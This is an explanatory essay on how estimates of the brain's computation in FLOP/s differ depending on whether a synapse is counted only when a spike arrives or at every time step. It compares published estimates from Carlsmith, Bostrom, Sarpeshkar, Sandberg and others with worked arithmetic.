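# Event-driven versus time-stepped accounting in estimates of the brain's computation

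## What is being counted, and how the two totals come apart

An estimate of the brain's computation is a figure for how much arithmetic a computer would have to do each second to match a human brain. The usual unit is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on numbers stored in a format like scientific notation. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the prospects for AI, lists estimates from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. Much of that spread reflects disagreement about how much biological detail to include, since a model of every molecule requires far more computation than a model of every cell. But some of it arises even between people who agree about the biology, because they differ on whether to count operations for a connection between two brain cells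 while no signal is passing through it.

Event-driven accounting counts a connection's operations only when a signal arrives, while time-stepped accounting counts them at every time step, whether or not a signal has arrived. With the same connections and the same number of operations per count, the time-stepped total is typically a thousand to ten thousand times larger.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

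A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. Branches called dendrites collect its inputs, and one long fibre, the axon, carries its output and splits at the far end to contact other cells at points called synapses. Pumps in the neuron's outer membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions different on its two sides, which produces a voltage called the membrane potential. When inputs push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and the voltage jumps briefly in an all-or-nothing pulse called a spike.

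The spike travels down the axon to the synapses at its end. There it can release a neurotransmitter, a chemical that crosses a narrow gap and opens channels in the receiving neuron, raising or lowering that neuron's membrane potential. The synaptic weight is the expected change in potential, which can be positive or negative. The arrival of one spike at one synapse is a synaptic event, so one spike from a neuron with 1,000 outgoing synapses produces 1,000 synaptic events.

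In the simplest model, a synaptic event takes one FLOP, which adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's membrane potential. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), the best-known recent study, starts from this model. Carlsmith wrote it for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) after consulting more than 30 experts. He compared four methods: adding up the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms; scaling up from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, such as the retina; reasoning from physical limits on how much computation the brain's energy could support; and reasoning from the brain's communication bandwidth. Using the first method, he found it plausible that somewhere between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s is enough to do what the brain does. Overall, he thought it more likely than not that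 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is necessary. He warned that these numbers are back-of-the-envelope.

The choice between event-driven and time-stepped accounting arises in the first method, which usually multiplies the number of synapses by how often each one is counted and by the FLOPs assigned each time.

### The inputs

Neurons are the best-counted item, though their number is still uncertain. The standard figure of 86 billion (8.6 × 10^10) comes from a 2009 study of four male brains. From those four brains, *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) calculates a 95% confidence interval for the mean of 73 to 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women, using the same technique, gives 61 to 73 billion, and no one has a clear explanation for the difference. The older figure of 100 billion, still common in calculations like these, became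 established in the literature around 1991 with no identifiable study behind it. Any of these figures will do here, because the neuron count affects the synaptic total only through the number of synapses, and an error of about a third is small compared with the other uncertainties.

Synapses are harder to count than neurons because they are only 200 to 500 nanometres across, are visible only under an electron microscope, and start to decay soon after death. Textbooks give an average of 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron, which makes 10^14 to 10^15 in all. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the same range, with 164 trillion (1.64 × 10^14) in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet.

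The third input, the mean firing rate, is where recent estimates part company with older ones. Rates are in hertz (Hz), here meaning spikes per second. As Carlsmith documents, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle in 1989 and the engineer Carver Mead in 1990 both assumed about 10 Hz. The philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed about 100 Hz in 1998, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 1999 had each connection performing 200 calculations a second. Carlsmith himself uses 0.1 to 1 Hz. (The physicist Max Tegmark had already used 1 Hz in 2017, so the older habit was not universal.)

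Two arguments favor a low average firing rate. The first is that recordings overrepresent active neurons. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* cites recordings from visual areas that average 3 to 4 Hz in cats and 14 to 18 Hz in macaques, but the experimenters sampled only cells that responded to the pictures. Perhaps 90% of neurons fire so seldom that such experiments tend to overlook them, which would lower the averages about tenfold, to between 0.3 and 1.8 Hz. The second argument is that spikes use energy, and on one well-known calculation the brain's supply allows the average cortical neuron only about 0.16 Hz. AI Impacts settles on 0.1 to 2 Hz for the whole brain but calls both arguments relatively weak. Zanichelli and colleagues report somewhat higher recorded baseline rates in humans, 0.5 to 4 Hz, though a bias toward active cells would inflate such recordings. Carlsmith allows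 for an average of 10 Hz, but that would require the energy calculation to be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude.

Multiplying 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 0.1 to 1 Hz gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second. The exact total is the sum of each neuron's firing rate times its number of outgoing synapses, so the rate should be averaged over synapses, but the published rates are averaged over neurons. The two averages agree if active neurons have about as many outgoing synapses as quiet ones. If active neurons have more, the true number of events is higher than this estimate. How unevenly firing is spread across neurons doesn't otherwise affect the total. If all neurons have similar synapse counts, a brain in which a tenth of them fire at 10 Hz and the rest stay silent has the same number of events as one in which every neuron fires at 1 Hz.

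### The two formulas

Let S be the number of synapses, r the mean firing rate, k the number of FLOPs per charge, and Δt the length of the time step in seconds. Then:

Event-driven cost = S × r × k

Time-stepped cost = S × k / Δt

The second formula contains no firing rate. A clock with steps of length Δt ticks 1/Δt times a second, and each tick incurs a charge at every synapse. If k is the same in both formulas, dividing the second by the first gives:

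Ratio = 1 / (r × Δt)

The product r × Δt is the average number of spikes that reach a synapse in one step. At a rate of 1 Hz and a step of one millisecond, it is 0.001, so a program that visits every synapse at every step makes a thousand visits for each spike. S and k cancel out of the ratio between the two totals. A better synapse count, or a fuller model of what a synapse does, would therefore change both totals by the same factor and leave the ratio unchanged, as long as the fuller model takes the same amount of computation per visit in both.

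With S = 10^14, k = 1 and a step of one millisecond, the totals are as follows.

| Mean firing rate | Event-driven total (FLOP/s) | Time-stepped total (FLOP/s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 Hz | 10^13 | 10^17 | 10,000 |
| 1 Hz | 10^14 | 10^17 | 1,000 |
| 10 Hz | 10^15 | 10^17 | 100 |
| 100 Hz | 10^16 | 10^17 | 10 |
| 1,000 Hz | 10^17 | 10^17 | 1 |

If a neuron has 1,000 incoming synapses, each carrying spikes at 1 Hz, one spike arrives per millisecond on average. An event-driven program does one addition for that spike. A time-stepped program with millisecond steps does 1,000 additions, and 999 of them add zero. Carlsmith calls the premise that a computer can skip those 999 the "sparse FLOPs assumption". Without it, his 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s at one FLOP per synapse per millisecond step, and shorter steps would need more.

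The table also shows why earlier writers had little reason to argue about whether to count idle synapses. Bostrom's 1998 estimate assumed 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, or 5 × 10^14 synapses. At his firing rate of 100 Hz, that gives 5 × 10^16 events per second, while updating every synapse each millisecond gives 5 × 10^17 updates per second, ten times as many. Kurzweil's 10^14 connections at 200 calculations per second give 2 × 10^16, a fifth of the time-stepped total of 10^17. These gaps are no bigger than the uncertainty in the synapse count. At 1 Hz, however, Bostrom's event total drops to 5 × 10^14 while the time-stepped total stays the same. The disagreement over idle synapses is therefore largely a result of lower estimates of the firing rate, which reduced only the event total.

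The bottom row of the table is a physical upper limit. After each spike, a neuron cannot fire again for a millisecond or so, its absolute refractory period, and AI Impacts puts a normal neuron's maximum firing rate at about 1,000 Hz. A time-stepped count with millisecond steps therefore equals an event-driven count for a brain in which every neuron fires at this maximum rate. Some estimates reach a similar total without mentioning time steps. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) uses the inverse of the refractory period, 1,000 to 2,000 per second, as each neuron's firing rate and assumes 1,000 to 10,000 FLOPs per spike. For 86 billion neurons this comes to between 8.6 × 10^16 and 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s, almost exactly the range of the time-stepped count. Real neurons fire at those rates only in rare bursts, if at all, so the result is best read as the brain's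 capacity rather than its normal activity.

This comparison assumes the same k on both sides, but the two values can differ. Delivering a spike might take several operations and an idle step only one, or the reverse. To allow for this, the ratio above is multiplied by the FLOPs per step and divided by the FLOPs per event. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOPs per synaptic event, to leave room for complications such as the gradual opening and closing of channels after a spike. At 100 FLOPs per event, one FLOP per idle step and a firing rate of 1 Hz, the thousandfold gap shrinks to tenfold.

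The top of Carlsmith's range and the bottom of the time-stepped range are both 10^17 FLOP/s, but they rest on different assumptions about what synapses do. Carlsmith's figure comes from 10^15 events per second at 100 FLOPs each, which assumes that synapses do complex work but only rarely. The time-stepped figure comes from 10^14 synapses at one FLOP for each of a thousand steps per second, which assumes that they do simple work all the time. A total given without its derivation doesn't show which assumption was used. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which uses the brain as a yardstick for a civilisation's computing, cites a literature running from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s, adopts 10^16, and attributes the hundredfold spread to the lack of any canonical answer to how much computation a brain does.

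### Three meanings of cost

"How much the brain computes" can mean at least three things, and a synapse with no spike may add nothing to the total under one meaning and a lot under another.

Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task that a brain can perform, given the right software. He compares this to the problem of someone who wants to build a bridge across a river and might study an old bridge nearby to judge whether there are enough bricks. If 100,000 bricks would do the old bridge's job, then 100,000 is enough, though a cleverer design might need far fewer. But if the old bridge is made of steel, it has no clear "equivalent" in bricks until someone says what the comparison is for. A brain's equivalent in FLOP/s is unclear for the same reason, since a brain is not made of FLOPs.

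If the requirement is only to perform the brain's tasks, the smaller total is enough, provided that a program that skips idle synapses can perform them all. Showing that the larger total is required means showing that skipping those synapses loses something the tasks depend on. Carlsmith points out that, for such estimates in general, it is harder to show that a budget is necessary than that it is sufficient. The burden of proof shifts when the goal is more than task performance. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces a brain's outputs through the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of detail. If that level includes what happens inside a synapse between spikes, the model must include those processes in idle synapses, even if they never affect behaviour.

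An estimate can also count the computation used to run a particular simulation on a particular machine. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion simple spiking neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. The machine sustained 24.44 petaFLOP/s, or about 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s. This figure measures how fast the machine worked during the run, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures in the table. The number of operations for one second of brain activity is that speed multiplied by the number of seconds the machine took to simulate it. Arithmetic was not the main constraint, since the simulation used roughly 1% of the nodes' combined theoretical peak of about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, calculated from the peak speed that Feng and colleagues give for each node. Delivering spikes involves little arithmetic but many scattered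 reads from memory, so the processors spend time waiting for data, which neither formula accounts for.

The brain itself runs on about 20 watts, some of which goes to pumping ions back across membranes whether or not a spike has just arrived. This energy use cannot be converted directly into either total, because no fixed number of FLOPs corresponds to a joule. A silent synapse can use energy on upkeep that a model can leave out, and, as Carlsmith notes, a process that uses very little energy can take a great deal of arithmetic to model. Energy use can still be evidence about how much a synapse could be doing between spikes.

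AI forecasters mostly care about how much computation would be enough to match the brain. Earlier forecasters, such as Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, tried to predict when affordable hardware would reach that level. The standard objection is that hardware is useless without software. Modern AI gets its software by training, which means running a system over and over while adjusting it, so training takes far more computation than use. One image classifier in Carlsmith's report takes about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture and took about 10^19 to train. Open Philanthropy commissioned his report partly as an input to his colleague Ajeya Cotra's study of when it might become feasible to train systems of various sizes. If the number of runs during training stays the same, a thousandfold change in the computation per run changes the training total by the same factor. *Estimating the Scale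 of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) also draws on Carlsmith's brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s to project how many AI systems with mind-like traits the world's chips could support.

When Carlsmith published, a V100, a processor card then common in AI work, cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10^14 FLOP/s. With 10^14 synapses, 1 Hz and one FLOP per charge, the event-driven total equals the peak output of one such card, while the time-stepped total equals that of a thousand cards, which would have cost about $10 million.

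## The case for charging only when a spike arrives

People who count synaptic events hold that a synapse with a fixed weight has nothing to compute until a spike reaches it. Carlsmith's sparse FLOPs assumption covers simple models of synaptic transmission, in which the weight stays the same during any time step without a spike. He budgets no FLOPs for those steps, and he budgets separately for learning, which changes weights.

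Carlsmith knew the artificial networks of the time often performed operations on zeros. He called this "more like an engineering challenge than a fundamental feature of the brain's task-performance". He was asking how many FLOP/s would be enough for the brain's tasks, and those tasks don't necessarily need the operations that some programs waste.

### What the event-based estimates multiply

Most published estimates based on synapse counts tally operations only when a spike arrives, and few include a justification for this choice. Their definitions of an operation also differ, so their totals are harder to compare than they look.

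Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses per second to get 10^16 "synapse operations" per second. He then made a second estimate that needs neither number. Many axons have a fatty insulating sheath with gaps about a millimetre apart, and a spike jumps from gap to gap. Merkle calculated that each jump uses about 5 × 10^-15 joules, the energy needed to recharge that stretch of membrane. If the brain has 10 watts available for signals, it can power 2 × 10^15 jumps per second.

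To convert jumps into synapse operations, Merkle had to infer the distance between synapses. A person recognises an image in about 100 milliseconds, which is enough time for a signal to cross at most 100 synapses at a millisecond each, along a path of about 100 millimetres. This gives one synapse per millimetre, and therefore 2 × 10^15 synapse operations per second. The spacing is the weak step, because an axon that contacts many cells in each millimetre would deliver many events per jump. Taken at face value, though, the energy-based estimate means that Merkle's 10^15 synapses could operate at an average of only 2 Hz, a fifth of the rate he had assumed.

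In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990), Mead wanted to show how little energy the brain spends per operation. He assumed that a pulse reaches each synapse about ten times a second and counted each arrival as a "complex" operation. The passage, as Carlsmith quotes it, gives 10^16 synapses and 10^16 operations per second, but ten pulses a second at each synapse would make 10^17. Carlsmith points out this error, and a count of 10^15 synapses would fix it and make Mead's figures agree with Merkle's.

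Besides synapses and firing rate, Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, also counted 5 bits per signal. He gave the result as 10^17 operations per second, though the exact product is 2.5 × 10^17. His unit is therefore closer to the bit than to the FLOP.

A note to Bostrom's estimate nearly addresses the question of idle synapses. He equated his firing rate of 100 Hz with a time resolution of 10 milliseconds, the average gap between spikes at that rate. At that resolution the event-driven and time-stepped counts are equal, because each synapse receives one spike per step on average. Bostrom thought a simulation would need steps of about 1 millisecond, and wrote that this would add an order of magnitude "in an unoptimized simulation". He evidently expected an optimised one to avoid some of the extra computation, though he didn't say how.

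The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar counted many more FLOPs per event. In a 2010 work that Carlsmith cites, he multiplied 240 trillion synapses by 5 Hz to get 1.2 × 10^15 events per second. At about 50 FLOPs each, the total is 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which he offered as a lower bound. In *Ultra Low-Power Biomedical and Bio-Inspired Systems* (2012), he puts the brain's efficiency at about 0.2 femtojoules (2 × 10^-16 joules) per FLOP. At 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s that comes to 12 watts, so the efficiency figure is probably the same estimate in other units and doesn't independently support the FLOP/s figure.

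AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* treats the same events as communication. TEPS, or traversed edges per second, is a benchmark of how fast a computer can follow links through a large random network. Each synapse counts as a link and each arriving spike as one traversal. Multiplying 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second gives 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 traversals per second. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, explains that the spike rate is for neurons because the rate at synapses had proved too hard to find.

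Carlsmith also reports that AI Impacts converts this figure to FLOP/s using the ratio found in eight supercomputers, which performed roughly 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each edge they traversed per second. This gives the brain 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The upper part of that range overlaps the time-stepped totals, but the estimate still counts events, assigning several hundred FLOPs to each. That number comes from how engineers balance supercomputers and is unrelated to what a synapse does.

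In *Brain efficiency: much more than you wanted to know*, the writer Jacob Cannell argues that the brain runs close to the physical limits of energy efficiency. He multiplies 2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.5 Hz and by 1 to 10 multiply-adds per event, where a multiply-add is one multiplication followed by one addition.

| Estimate | Synapses | Events per synapse per second | Charge per event | Stated total per second |
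|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle | 10^15 | 10 | 1 synapse operation | 10^16 |
| Mead, as quoted by Carlsmith | 10^16 | 10 | 1 "complex" operation | 10^16 |
| Bostrom | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 bits | 10^17 |
| Sarpeshkar's 2010 figures, from Carlsmith | 2.4 × 10^14 | 5 | about 50 FLOPs | 6 × 10^16 |
| AI Impacts | 1.8–3.2 × 10^14 | 0.1–2 | 1 traversal | 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 |
| Cannell | 2 × 10^14 | 0.5 | 1–10 multiply-adds | 10^14 to 10^15 |
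| Carlsmith | 10^14–10^15 | 0.1–1 | 1–100 FLOPs | 10^13 to 10^17 |

At a common rate of 1 Hz, every row would give between 10^14 and 10^15 events per second, except for Mead's, because of its synapse count. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Carlsmith says of such estimates in general that they share one basic approach, and that none of them is a good guide if the approach is wrong. All seven estimates here leave out idle synapses, so their agreement cannot show that leaving them out is safe.

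### Why an idle synapse adds nothing

The argument itself is short. Suppose a program advances a network in steps of one millisecond. At each step, the synaptic input to a neuron with n incoming synapses is

input = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where each w is a synapse's weight and each s is 1 if a spike has just arrived there and 0 if none has. A term with s = 0 is zero whatever its weight. The sum over only those synapses that received a spike is therefore exactly equal to the full sum, with no approximation.

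A program can take advantage of this by keeping a list of each neuron's outgoing synapses. When a neuron spikes, the program goes through that neuron's list and adds each synapse's weight to the potential of the receiving neuron. It never visits the synapses of neurons that stayed silent.

In a simple model, a program can wait for the next spike before updating the receiving neuron, even though the neuron changes between spikes. After a spike raises the neuron's potential, its membrane leaks and the potential falls back towards its resting value. A program that ignored the leak would soon have the wrong potential, but the leak follows a known curve, so the program can calculate how far the potential has fallen once the next spike arrives.

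Let V be the membrane potential measured from its resting value, so that V = 0 at rest. In the leaky integrate-and-fire model, a standard simple model of a spiking neuron, V shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size:

dV/dt = −V/τ

The constant τ is the time V takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value. Dividing both sides by V and integrating from t₀, the time of the last update, gives

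V(t) = V(t₀) × exp(−(t − t₀)/τ)

When a spike arrives at time t through a synapse of weight w, the program applies this formula, adds w, and stores the new potential and time. This takes a subtraction, a division, an exponential, a multiplication and an addition. The length of the gap changes only the number inside the exponential, so a gap of a second takes no more operations than a gap of a millisecond.

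Suppose a neuron with τ = 20 ms and w = 1 mV starts at rest, stays below its threshold and receives spikes at 0, 5 and 30 ms.

| Spike arrives | Gap since last spike | V just before | V just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | none | 0 mV | 1 mV |
| 5 ms | 5 ms | 1 × exp(−0.25) = 0.78 mV | 1.78 mV |
| 30 ms | 25 ms | 1.78 × exp(−1.25) = 0.51 mV | 1.51 mV |

The program needs three updates, while a program with 1 ms steps needs about thirty. The extra steps don't improve accuracy. If each step multiplies V by exp(−1/20), the exact decay over one millisecond, the stepped program also reaches 1.51 mV. If it uses the common shortcut of subtracting a twentieth of V each time, it ends at 1.49 mV, which is slightly too low.

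The three spikes could have come through three different synapses without changing the calculation. All contributions to V decay with the same τ, so their sum decays the same way, and one number per neuron is enough to track the effect of all past input. Once a synapse has delivered its weight, the program doesn't need to process it again until its next spike.

The firing decision in this model can also be event-driven. Without input, V only moves towards rest and cannot cross the threshold, so the program has to check for a crossing only after it adds a weight. Carlsmith reports that both Sarpeshkar and the AI researcher Paul Christiano seemed to think firing decisions could be computed less than once per time step.

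The formula also contains no step length. Recording a spike at 5.137 ms rather than 5 ms takes more digits but no more updates, whereas halving the step in a time-stepped count doubles the total. AI Impacts makes the related point that if a neuron could send its signal at twice as many distinguishable moments, each message would carry only one extra bit.

The example overstates how many updates the method saves, because its neuron receives only three spikes in 30 ms. A neuron with 1,000 synapses, each receiving spikes at 1 Hz, gets about one per millisecond. At that rate, a program that updates the potential at every arrival would do so about as often as a program with a 1 ms clock. It would still avoid the work at the roughly 999 synapses where no spike arrived. More detailed neuron models can also lack a formula for updating the potential in one jump.

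### How much to charge for each event

One FLOP per spike covers only the addition of the weight. Some estimates also count a multiplication, because artificial networks multiply each input by a weight. Carlsmith replies that a spike is all or nothing, so the weight is only ever multiplied by 1 or 0. If the input is a firing rate, the multiplication is needed, but encoding one rate takes several spikes, so the count per spike is still below two FLOPs. Cannell allows up to ten operations, partly because he thinks the timing of spikes lets them carry graded values.

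The one-jump update already takes more than one FLOP. It consists of adding the weight, three other simple operations and an exponential. The exponential alone may take a processor ten or more operations unless it looks the value up in a table. A program that applies the whole update at each event might therefore use ten or twenty FLOPs on it.

A biological synapse may need more than one FLOP per event. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter*, Pearlmutter, a computer scientist, told Carlsmith that deep neural networks use one FLOP per event. In the brain, he said, timing matters a good deal, and a synapse's chance of releasing neurotransmitter depends on its recent spikes. He was unsure how many FLOPs this would add. Carlsmith guesses that such short-term changes take at least a few per event. Release is also random, and the chance that a spike triggers it ranges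 from less than 10% at some sites to more than 90% at others. Carlsmith expects imitating this randomness to take little compute, and an event-driven program has to draw a random number only when a spike arrives.

Sarpeshkar's per-spike estimate is the most instructive, because most of it covers what happens after the spike. The channels that a spike opens take time to close, so current keeps flowing into the receiving cell. Sarpeshkar assigned 40 FLOPs to this response, which he took to last 20 ms, and learning brought the total to about 50. Carlsmith wasn't sure exactly what Sarpeshkar had in mind. The 40 FLOPs would fit a program that follows the response in twenty steps of 1 ms and uses two FLOPs per step.

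On that reading, an event-driven count can include activity between spikes by paying for all of it in advance. Suppose the activity after a spike lasts T seconds, and a program follows it in steps of Δt at m FLOPs per step. One event then costs m × T/Δt FLOPs, and a synapse that receives r spikes per second costs r times as much. A program that never stops stepping through the synapse spends m/Δt per second. Dividing the event-driven cost by the time-stepped cost leaves

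r × T

which is the fraction of the time that the synapse is active, provided that one response ends before the next begins. At 1 Hz and 20 ms it is 0.02, so the event-driven program does a fiftieth of the work even though it steps through every response in full. At Sarpeshkar's 5 Hz it does a tenth.

Carlsmith chose his upper figure of 100 FLOPs partly to cover Sarpeshkar's 40. At one FLOP per millisecond, 100 FLOPs would be enough to simulate a tenth of a second of activity after every spike, which may be more than he needs. Adam Marblestone, one of the scientists he consulted, told him that a model without the time course of this activity would get the wrong output, because it matters whether incoming spikes coincide. But Marblestone and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador both thought a model could probably summarise the time course with little computation or leave it out.

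Event-driven accounting no longer lowers the estimate when r × T reaches 1. For example, if a spike sets off changes that last a second, and spikes arrive once a second, the synapse is never idle. The slower chemical changes involved in learning are the most likely to last that long.

The number of operations to count per event is at least as uncertain as how to treat idle synapses. Carlsmith's survey of the literature includes a 1996 estimate by Robert Freitas, who counted each spike as one bit and every 64 bits as one operation, and a 2005 estimate by Kurzweil, who allowed 1,000 calculations per event for interactions within dendrites. These counts differ by a factor of 64,000, which is more than the usual gap between time-stepped and event-driven totals.

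### What the position assumes

Carlsmith's version of the argument requires weights that stay fixed between spikes, but a slightly weaker assumption is enough. In the simple model, a weight has no effect until a spike arrives, so it can drift in the meantime as long as the program can calculate its new value directly when the next spike arrives. Weight changes that a spike triggers can be counted as part of that event, which is how Sarpeshkar's figure accounts for learning. The assumption would fail if a weight depended on a continuing process that had to be simulated step by step.

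The position also requires that cells affect one another only through spikes, and some cells don't work that way. The light-sensitive cells of the retina never spike. They release neurotransmitter continuously, in graded amounts, so a count of spikes would leave out their computation. But there are only about 100 million of them, too few to make much difference to a total for the whole brain. Within the brain, neurons also exchange current through direct electrical connections, and non-neuronal cells send signals too. Carlsmith estimates these separately and finds it plausible that they need far fewer FLOPs than spikes do. Bostrom likewise thought that neurotransmitter levels, though vital to the brain, carry insignificant information compared with the pattern of synapses.

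Stephen Larson, whom Carlsmith also consulted, doubted, however, that there is strong evidence for treating spikes and synaptic inputs as the most informative processes to study (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson*). Neuroscientists may emphasize them because they are the easiest to measure. That doubt applies to every estimate in the table, and to time-stepped counts that follow the same few quantities at each synapse. It weakens any inference from the fact that neuroscientists usually leave out idle synapses, though it doesn't show that those synapses do anything a model needs.

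The last requirement is a machine that can skip zeros. The shorter sum saves operations only if the program can find the active synapses without examining the others. A processor that multiplies every entry in a table of weights performs as many operations as the time-stepped count, even when nearly every input is zero.

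## The case for charging every synapse at every time step

People who count operations for every synapse at every time step accept that a computer can skip adding zeros. Their strongest argument is that an idle synapse still has a state that keeps changing, and a model that ignores the change may stop behaving like a brain. Published estimates seldom spell this out. Carlsmith describes time steps as a default method among various experts, and the argument for the default has to come mostly from the biology.

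### Estimates that count steps

The fullest example is a 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, whose own 1998 estimate had counted signals. They wanted to know when computers could run a simulation faithful enough to stand in for a particular brain. Since nobody knew how much detail that would take, they estimated the computation needed at a series of levels, from connected brain regions down to single molecules. For most levels, they multiplied the number of things to simulate by the FLOPs each one needs per time step and by the number of time steps per second.

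| Level of detail | Things simulated | FLOPs per thing per step | Steps per second | Stated total (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 100 | 10^15 |
| Spiking neural network | 10^15 connections | 10 | 1,000 | 10^18 |
| Metabolome (the cell's small molecules) | 10^18 concentrations | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^25 |
| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 1,000 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

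Sandberg and Bostrom estimate the required computation from the number of synapses, without using a firing rate. They count synapses because each one has its own dynamics, so the number of changing quantities in a neuron grows at least in proportion to its number of synapses.

The spiking network is the level to compare with other synapse counts, but as Carlsmith noticed, the inputs in its row multiply to 10^19, ten times the stated total. The other three rows multiply correctly. Either one FLOP per connection or 10^14 connections would give 10^18, but it's unclear from the table which number is wrong. A factor of ten hardly matters in a table that spans 28 orders of magnitude, but it is as large as the whole range of the time-stepped count, 10^17 to 10^18. An event-driven count of the same 10^15 connections, at 10 FLOPs each and 1 Hz, would give 10^16 FLOP/s.

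Sandberg and Bostrom also took an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation. AI Impacts gives 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s for the three levels that participants found most plausible. The lowest of these figures is for the spiking network. The poll is weak evidence because people who attend such a workshop are not a random sample of neuroscientists, and Carlsmith suspects strong selection effects.

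Carlsmith names the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who founded the Blue Brain Project to simulate brain tissue in detail, as another expert who counts computation by time step. He cites a 2018 video in which Markram estimates that a real-time molecular simulation of the brain would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s. In 2012, the science writer Mitchell Waldrop reported a Markram estimate of about 10^18 FLOP/s for a very detailed simulation. The 2018 figure is about 400 billion times larger. Only a difference in biological detail could produce a gap that size, so comparing the two estimates tells us little about how much computation idle synapses require.

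A third estimate is harder to classify. Dettmers (2015), in *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, arrived at 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s by treating each neuron as a small convolutional network, the kind of artificial network that recognises images by passing filters over them. Byrnes (2021), in *Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near*, sets out the calculation:

8.6 × 10^10 × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) = 1.075 × 10^21

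The first number is the neuron count, and 10,000 is the number of synapses per neuron. Each neuron has 50 dendrites with five branches each. The remaining two fives stand for the five most recent time steps. Earlier input still has an effect because charged particles linger in the cell.

The 200 could be a rate of steps or a rate of spikes. Byrnes reads it as 200 simulation steps per second, or one every 5 milliseconds, but Dettmers also gives 200 per second as the average firing rate in Kurzweil's model. Both readings give the same total, as they did for Bostrom's 100 Hz and 10-millisecond steps. At a realistic firing rate, the totals would differ. The rest of the model fits the step reading better, because Dettmers represents the traffic between axons and synapses as a multiplication of dense matrices, in which every synapse takes part every time, with or without a spike.

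Counting idle synapses nevertheless accounts for very little of the 10^21 total. Visiting 8.6 × 10^14 synapses 200 times a second gives 1.7 × 10^17 visits per second, which is typical of time-stepped estimates. The remaining factor of 6,250 comes from pairing every synapse with each of 250 dendritic branches, and five past states of the synapse with five of the branch.

Byrnes rejects both pairings. Most synapses are far from any given branch, so he would add the cost of the branches to the cost of the synapses instead of multiplying them. A program can also keep track of the past in a few state variables, without a separate operation for each earlier step. He thinks the figure is about 50,000 times too high overall, with only about a factor of ten coming from skipping synapses that have been quiet for hundreds of milliseconds. He doesn't offer the reduced number as his own estimate, but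 in a December 2025 note he says he is more confident in the critique than ever.

### What changes between spikes

Dettmers considered 10^21 a lower bound, partly because it leaves out the chemistry inside neurons. He pointed to findings that neurons learn through proteins and local voltages even when they do not fire. If so, counting spikes leaves out some of what the brain does.

Much of the activity between spikes is an after-effect of the last spike. The channels of the NMDA receptor, which is important in learning, are especially slow to close. The current through them also depends on the voltage of the receiving cell, so the effects of different inputs don't simply add up. Carlsmith describes a 2020 study in which David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed model of a cortical neuron. They needed seven layers when the model included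 NMDA currents, but a single hidden layer was enough when those currents were removed.

This is good evidence that slow receptors make a neuron harder to imitate, though the neuron being imitated was a model, and the researchers thought a smaller network might be found. It is weaker evidence about idle synapses, because the difficulty could lie in how a dendrite combines its inputs. In that case, the computation should be counted as part of the firing decision.

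The state of the sending side of a synapse also depends on earlier spikes. It stores neurotransmitter in small packets called vesicles, and a rapid series of spikes can use them up faster than the cell replaces them. Short-term changes in a synapse's strength last from hundreds of milliseconds to a few seconds, so at a firing rate of 1 Hz, some are still under way when the next spike arrives.

Carlsmith is broadly persuaded that slow processes need few updates, but he also gives reasons to doubt it. A rare change can still depend on variables that move quickly. In one common form of learning, whether a synapse strengthens or weakens depends on the timing of spikes to within a few milliseconds, although the resulting change may last for hours. Eve Marder, who studies the circuit that controls a crustacean's stomach, told him that the usual division between fast and slow processes partly reflects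 the limits of experiments and computers. In a living nervous system, the two interact. If a model had to update its slow variables as often as its fast ones, every variable would add to the computation at every step.

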